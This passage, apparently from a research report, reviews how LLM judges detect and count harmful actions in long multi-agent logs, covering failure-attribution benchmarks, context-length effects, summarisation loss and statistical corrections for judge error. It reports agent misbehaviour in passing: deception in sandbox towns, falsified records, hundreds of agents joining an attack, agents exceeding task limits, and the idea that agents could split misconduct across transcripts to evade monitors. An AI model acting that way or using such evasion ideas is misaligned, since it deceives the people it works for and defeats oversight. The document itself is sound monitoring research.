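An outside model could affordably repeat the analysis on 100 randomly chosen transcripts. This would cost about $30,000 if the cost per transcript were the same as in the original investigation. People could then read the transcripts where the two models' findings differ. Adding a few transcripts with known misconduct would also show how often each model understates it.

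### Which agent, and at which step

After a failure, developers often want to know which agent caused it and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could answer this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and attributes the failure to the earliest such error. Labelling the logs took three experts a total of 84 hours.

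They tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These are the average results:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Seeing the whole log helped the judge identify the agent but made it worse than chance at finding the step. A combined method identified the agent from the whole log, then went through only that agent's steps. On logs from a hand-built system, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), the three main methods almost never found the right step.

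*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on longer records, using 148 logs that contained 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks for identifying both the type and location of errors. Accuracy in locating errors tended to be lower for longer logs (a correlation of −0.38). The longest log had about 8 million tokens, roughly eight times what the model could read at once.

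Newer models do better, but still find the exact step in only a minority of long logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Five existing methods, tested with the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When logs, but in only 3% to 13% of the new ones. On a sample of 200 of the new runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the step 17% of the time when it read the whole log at once and 30% with a method the researchers designed for long logs.

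Some of these "wrong" answers may be debatable. When two people labelled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements to produce the final labels.

When a failure is collective, the question of which agent caused it may have no right answer. The five fishers who each wanted 12 tons a month emptied the lake in month 3. If one of them had caught nothing in the first month and nobody had changed their later catches, the lake would have emptied in month 4. No single catch was decisive in that sense. The definition used by Zhang, Yin and colleagues also corrects the actions that come after the error. Under that definition the lake survives, but the blame falls on whichever fisher happens to be listed first in the log. A judge told to name the culprit will probably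 name someone, so its list of possible answers should include "no single agent".

### Whether length itself is the problem

Long logs often come from harder tasks and different systems, so lower accuracy on them doesn't prove length is the cause. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues divided their runs into five groups by length, all six methods did best on the shortest group. But accuracy did not fall steadily after that, and their own method's score rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also found that every method it tested had more trouble locating errors in longer logs, and attributes this to diluted evidence. Other research in 2026 found that frontier models miss more harmful actions in longer transcripts.

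An experiment by Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, comes closer to isolating the amount a judge reads, though on a much smaller scale. They studied judges that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. They built pairs of plans that were identical except for the last action, which was correct in one plan and wrong in the other, such as cancelling a different customer's order. Each judge reviewed the last action either alone or together with up to seven actions before it. These are the results for two of the six judges on shop tasks:

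| Actions reviewed | GPT-5.6 Sol: bad plans rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: good plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 9.7% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 29.0% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 90.3% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both judges rejected everything when they reviewed eight actions, so their verdicts didn't distinguish good plans from bad ones. Results for the bad plans alone would make longer reviews look safer. Han and colleagues therefore score judges by the share of bad plans rejected minus the share of good plans rejected, which is 0 for a judge that rejects everything.

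Eight actions is not a long log, and the judge also had less information in the longer reviews, because the agent hadn't yet carried out the planned actions and their results were missing. For the main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, the score fell from 0.602 at two actions to 0.035 at eight, but it recovered to 0.490 when the researchers supplied the missing results. About four fifths of the drop therefore came from missing information. A finished log normally includes the results, so a longer one won't necessarily make a judge reject everything. But the experiment does show the risk of giving a judge part of a log without the facts it needs to interpret it.

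### What each remedy loses

Splitting a log into chunks keeps each input short, but a harm spread over many chunks may not be visible in any one of them, as with the seven polite refusals in the energy stewards example.

Rereading the log doesn't help with this, because no chunk contains the pattern, but it can catch harms the judge overlooked by chance. If each pass catches 60% of harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, three passes will catch 94% and wrongly flag 14%. But errors by the same model are rarely independent, as the second opinion about the malicious code showed. Combining verdicts can also be less accurate than using the best one. When Han and colleagues took a majority vote over reviews of different lengths, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rejected 58% of good plans, compared with 10% when it reviewed one action at a time.

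Having the judge look for new evidence seems to work better than asking it to think again. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that continued searching gave consistently better results on the two datasets with the longest logs. On shorter logs, the judge's first attempt had already covered most of the evidence.

Layered summaries let a judge cover a whole population. One model summarises each chunk, another summarises the summaries, and so on until the result is short enough to read. Each layer keeps what looks important, which favours dramatic events over routine ones. Suppose each layer keeps an open threat 95% of the time and a polite refusal 30% of the time. After two layers, a threat has a 90% chance of surviving, but on average fewer than one of the seven refusals remains, so someone reading only the final summary would have no reason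 to suspect the stewards.

Passing numbers as well as prose up through the layers can reduce this loss. If every summary must include the number of refused requests and how full the store was at the time, code can add up the refusals exactly. But the researcher has to choose those fields in advance. *TraceSIR* (2026), which describes a system that converts long logs to a condensed format before analysing them, acknowledges that very large collections may need extra levels of aggregation.

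Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed a method that uses summaries only to decide where to look. It summarises each segment of the log, picks out steps that may matter and retrieves their original text. It also retrieves earlier instructions from other agents, to check whether the error began there. The final verdict is therefore based mainly on the original log, so a misleading summary does less damage. However, a step that the summaries omit may never reach the judge. In a test on 200 runs, replacing the selected evidence with evenly spaced excerpts lowered exact-step accuracy from 28% to 22%, but this difference could be due to chance.

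Searching first also tends to find only what someone thought to look for. Each of the twelve sweeps in the Hugging Face investigation covered one question, and the investigators added the one on falsified records only after they had come across examples. *Taxi* (2026) describes a more open-ended approach, which groups similar steps from many runs and then examines the groups. One group showed that agents were repeatedly exploring beyond the stated limits of their tasks, which nobody had noticed because each run had still completed its task. Grouping could find the seven refusals, which resemble one another, but it is less suited to finding a single lie that resembles nothing else in the log. A group of similar actions also doesn't show that the agents coordinated them.

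In the Hugging Face case, a judge could find evidence in individual transcripts, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack and many discussed it openly in their reasoning. The spread of harm over many agents was therefore not the main difficulty. Some critics worry that future agents will divide up their misconduct so that no single transcript contains clear evidence.

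For harms like that, it makes sense to start with totals over the whole population. In the stewards' sandbox, code could find the day when refusals rose while the store was nearly full, and a judge could then read every message the stewards sent each other in the day or two before. This keeps the reading short without splitting up the pattern, but it works only if the harm affects something the sandbox measures. If a hundred agents each told a neighbour one small lie, the totals would look normal unless the lies changed where credits went or how agents voted.

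## Turning flags into an estimate of harm

Even when a judge has all the context it needs, the number of flags can differ greatly from the number of harms. Suppose that a log contains 70,000 actions, about as many as the five Emergence World logs combined, and that 70 of them are harmful. If the judge catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it produces 56 correct flags and about 350 false ones, a precision of about 14%.

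The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 0.1%. The same judge would do much better in a sandbox with more harm:

| Base rate | Harmful actions | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,000 | 5,915 | 95% |
| 1% | 700 | 907 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 406 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 356 | 2% |

When harm is rare, the number of flags barely changes with the amount of harm. If a new rule in the sandbox cut harmful actions from 70 to 7, the number of flags would fall by only 12%.

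Specificity is the share of harmless actions that the judge leaves unflagged, here 99.5%. The Emergence World judge had a higher specificity on deception. Even if every flag that the ledger check didn't confirm was false, the judge wrongly flagged only 42 of roughly 70,000 actions, a specificity above 99.9%. But about a quarter of the flags that the check could confirm or refute were wrong.

### Correcting the flag rate

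A judge's flags come from harmful actions that it catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this Rogan-Gladen correction for LLM judges. In the example, the flag rate is 0.5795%, so the formula gives (0.005795 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

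But this works only because we know the judge's exact error rates. A researcher who was slightly wrong about specificity would get a very different answer:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.226% | 158 |
| 99.5% | 0.100% | 70 |
| 99.4% | −0.026% | −18 |

A mistake about recall matters much less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% would raise the estimate from 70 to 80.

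Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. If people label 1,000 actions as harmless and the judge flagged five of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 98.8% to 99.8%. The estimated number of harmful actions could then range from below zero to about 370.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case of this problem. For one catalogue of films, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). This avoids an impossible number, but readers may take the zero to mean that there was no harm when the data are too weak to show whether there was any.

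The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check marked none of 100 conversations as failed, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. With a flag rate of zero, the formula can't give a positive estimate, whatever the true rate is. The judge may still have noticed the defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation failed never used the judge's scores. A count of zero is therefore a reason to check whether the judge's flags reach the final total.

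When harm is rare, correcting for the judge's errors can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Suppose people label a random sample of the 70,000 actions. They could use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates, or they could calculate the share of labelled actions that are harmful. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, the corrected estimate has about eight times the variance of that share. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark.

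### Which entries to check

Labels are more useful when researchers choose what to label. If they read all 406 flags, they will find the 56 real harms and discard the 350 false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on specificity. The estimated total is then 56 divided by recall, which is 70 if recall is 80% and 112 if it is 50%.

If there are too many flags to read, reviewers can still estimate the harm from a random sample, though less precisely. For example, if 14 of 100 flags sampled from the 406 were real harms, the estimated number of real harms among all 406 would be between 32 and 91.

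To estimate recall, reviewers also have to read actions that the judge did not flag. Suppose they read 300 at random and find no harm. When a random sample of n actions contains no harm, the upper 95% limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. For 300 actions the limit is 1%, or about 700 missed cases in 70,000 actions, so recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

The judge in the example missed 14 harmful actions, or about one in 5,000 of the actions it left unflagged. A sample of 300 unflagged actions would contain none of them 94% of the time. Reading 3,000 entries without finding harm would lower the upper limit on missed cases to about 70, and reading 15,000 would lower it to 14.

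The judge's recall for deception in Emergence World is unknown. The 39 confirmed deceptions imply a total of about 49 if recall was 80%, or 195 if it was 20%.

Planting known violations is an easier way to estimate recall. GPT-4o caught 14 of the 16 planted violations in the test by Dev and colleagues, which puts its recall between 62% and 98%. At that recall, the 56 confirmed harms in the example would imply a total of 57 to 91. This estimate assumes that real harms are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is often doubtful.

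Stratified sampling means dividing the log into groups, sampling each group at its own rate, and weighting each labelled entry by the number of entries it represents. The simplest version has two groups:

1. Read all 406 flagged actions. Each counts once.
2. Read a random 3,000 of the 69,594 unflagged actions. Each represents about 23.
3. Add the harms found in the first group to 23 times the harms found in the second.

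The standard error of this total is about 18 harmful actions. Reading the same number of actions chosen at random from the whole log would give a standard error of about 38.

Dividing the unflagged actions further can make the estimate more precise if researchers can guess where the missed harms are. Suppose that agents ask for credits in 2,000 unflagged messages, and that 10 of the 14 missed harms are among them. Reading 500 of those messages and 2,500 of the other unflagged actions would lower the standard error from 18 to about 12. Other promising groups include actions that a second judge flagged and those where the judge reported low confidence.

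Calculating recall without the weights would give about 99% instead of 80%, because the 3,406 labelled actions contain the 56 harms that the judge caught and, on average, fewer than one that it missed.

There is no standard size for a validation set. In their guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their data, but they list the right size as an open question. A quarter of this log would be 17,500 actions. A fixed share seems a poor rule, because the number of labels needed depends mostly on how rare the harm is and how precise the estimate has to be.

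### Prediction-powered inference

Another method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a model's predictions for a large dataset with human labels for a small part of it. In its simplest form, a researcher would:

1. Calculate the judge's flag rate over the whole log.
2. Have people label a random sample of the same log.
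3. Subtract the judge's flag rate in the sample from the share of the sample that people labelled harmful.
4. Add this difference to the flag rate for the whole log.

Suppose people label 7,000 actions and find 7 harmful, while the judge flagged 41 of the 7,000. The difference is (7 − 41) ÷ 7,000 = −0.486%. Adding this to the flag rate of 0.580% gives 0.094%, or about 66 harmful actions.

The method corrects the judge's bias without separate estimates of recall and specificity. But it doesn't help much here, because so many of the flags are false. The number of false flags in the sample varies by chance, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 60 harmful actions. Using the 7,000 labels alone would give a standard error of about 26.

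*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. For a weight λ (lambda), the estimate is:

share harmful in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the whole log − flag rate in the sample)

The simple version sets λ = 1, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.14, which lowers the standard error only from 26 to 25. The judge is much more useful when harm is common. If 20% of messages were deceptive and the judge had 80% recall and 95% specificity, using its flags would lower the standard error more than doubling the number of labels would.

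Lee and colleagues point out that the labelled sample must have the same base rate as the log. Researchers often build a validation set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. With 100 of each, people would label 50% of the cases harmful and the judge would flag about 40%. Adding the difference of nearly 10 percentage points to the log's flag rate would give an estimate of about 10%, a hundred times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's recall and specificity are the same in the validation set and the log, but 100 harmless cases are far too few to measure specificity for this log.

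### Flags that come in clusters

The calculations so far treat each action as independent, but harmful actions often come in groups. The 29 deception flags in Emergence World's Claude world came from about six episodes and fell on seven of the run's 17 dates.

If the 29 flags were independent events, a 95% interval for the expected number of flags would run from 19 to 42. If they came from six independent episodes, the interval would be 2 to 13 episodes, or 11 to 63 flags at about five flags per episode. The researcher should define an episode before counting, for example as all the messages in which one agent makes the same false claim on the same day.

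Even the wider interval describes only how often episodes occur in this particular town. A claim about Claude towns in general requires several runs.

A cluster bootstrap calculates an interval without assuming that flags in the same group are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies one to 82 scientific papers, each with many pairs of review comments that a judge had classified. For a sandbox, the steps would be:

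1. Draw as many runs as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the flag rate over all the actions in those runs.
3. Draw new values for recall and specificity that reflect the uncertainty in the validation data.
4. Apply the Rogan-Gladen correction.
5. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

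This method needs a reasonable number of runs. The interval will usually be too narrow with five runs, and with only one it leaves out all the variation between runs because every draw selects the same run.

### When error rates differ between conditions

Researchers sometimes assume that a judge's errors cancel out when they compare two conditions. This is true only if the judge makes the same errors in both. Suppose that each condition has 10,000 messages:

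| | Deceptive messages | Recall | Specificity | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, condition A | 100 | 80% | 99% | 179 |
| Example 1, condition B | 100 | 80% | 97% | 377 |
| Example 2, condition A | 100 | 80% | 99% | 179 |
| Example 2, condition B | 200 | 40% | 99% | 178 |

In the first example, conditions A and B have equal rates of deception, but B seems more than twice as deceptive. In the second, B has twice as much deception as A, but the flag counts are almost identical.

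Differences in the agents' writing style or in how many true accusations they make could have this effect. Letting agents send messages could also have it, because the judge then has more text to misclassify.

Correcting both conditions with the same error rates can enlarge a false difference between them. In the first example, applying condition A's recall and specificity to condition B gives an estimate of 351 deceptive messages, so the false difference grows from about twofold to 3.5-fold.

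*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found an even worse distortion in real data. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
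| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The first two methods pick the wrong model with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoids this but makes the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ picks the right model, but it estimates a lead three times the true one, and its interval excludes the true value. None of these methods can give a precise comparison with a judge this inaccurate.

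Fiedler recommends checking recall + specificity − 1 for each model before making any correction. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this number, so an error of one point in the numerator becomes about 11 points for Gemma.

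### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a way to assess a judge and answer the main research question in the same analysis, in *Skewed Score* (2025). People and the judge grade some of the same material, and a regression model estimates how much each grade depends on who graded it and what they were grading. For yes-or-no flags in a sandbox, the model could be:

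log-odds of a flag = baseline + judge effect + condition effect + extra effect of the judge in that condition

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets a regression add effects together. The judge effect shows whether the judge flags more than people do overall. The condition effect is the difference between the conditions, and the last term shows whether the judge and people disagree about that difference. In the first example above, people would find equal amounts of deception in both conditions, while the judge's odds of flagging a message would be about 2.1 times as high in condition B. The last term would measure this discrepancy.

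The framework can also include effects for individual graders and items. In a sandbox, one would add an effect for each run so that the model doesn't treat thousands of actions from the same town as independent. The framework is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each effect. AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the framework, explains that it works for scores and counts as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

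In one of the paper's examples, the graders' scores seem to agree no better than chance, but they agree much more after the model removes each grader's general tendency to score high or low. The graders had largely agreed about which answers were better but differed in how strict they were.

All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how well it works on real logs. The priors also need changing when harm is rare. For a yes-or-no outcome, the paper's baseline prior puts most of its probability on rates between about 12% and 88%. A rate of 0.1% is nearly seven standard deviations from the centre of that prior, so with few labels the model could greatly overestimate harm.

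Comparing overall flag rates can also hide errors that cancel out. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together they moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. Such a judge may be accurate enough to estimate a rate but not to decide which agent to shut down.

### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use LLM judges. Adapted to a sandbox and extended to cover runs and episodes, it would include:

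- **What the number measures:** the definition of harm, whether the count is of actions, episodes or runs, and how much of the log the judge failed to process.
- **The judge:** the model and version, the full prompt, and how much of the log it read at once.
- **The validation data:** how many flagged and unflagged entries people checked, how the researchers chose them, and whether the reviewers could see the ledger or the judge's verdicts.
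- **The judge's errors:** recall and specificity for each condition, with intervals and the counts behind them.
- **The estimate:** the raw flag rate next to the corrected one, the method of correction, and any negative result before rounding up to zero.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of runs, and whether the interval reflects variation between actions, episodes or runs as well as uncertainty about the judge.

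The labelling form in the recommender study showed reviewers the judge's verdict. The study acknowledges that this could have biased their labels towards agreeing with the judge.

A short statement of the result can cover much of this. For the example log, it might read: "The judge flagged 406 of 70,000 actions, and reviewers confirmed 56 of the flags. They found no harm in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged actions, so we estimate that this run contained between 56 and about 125 harmful actions. We have only one run and can't say how much the number would vary between runs."
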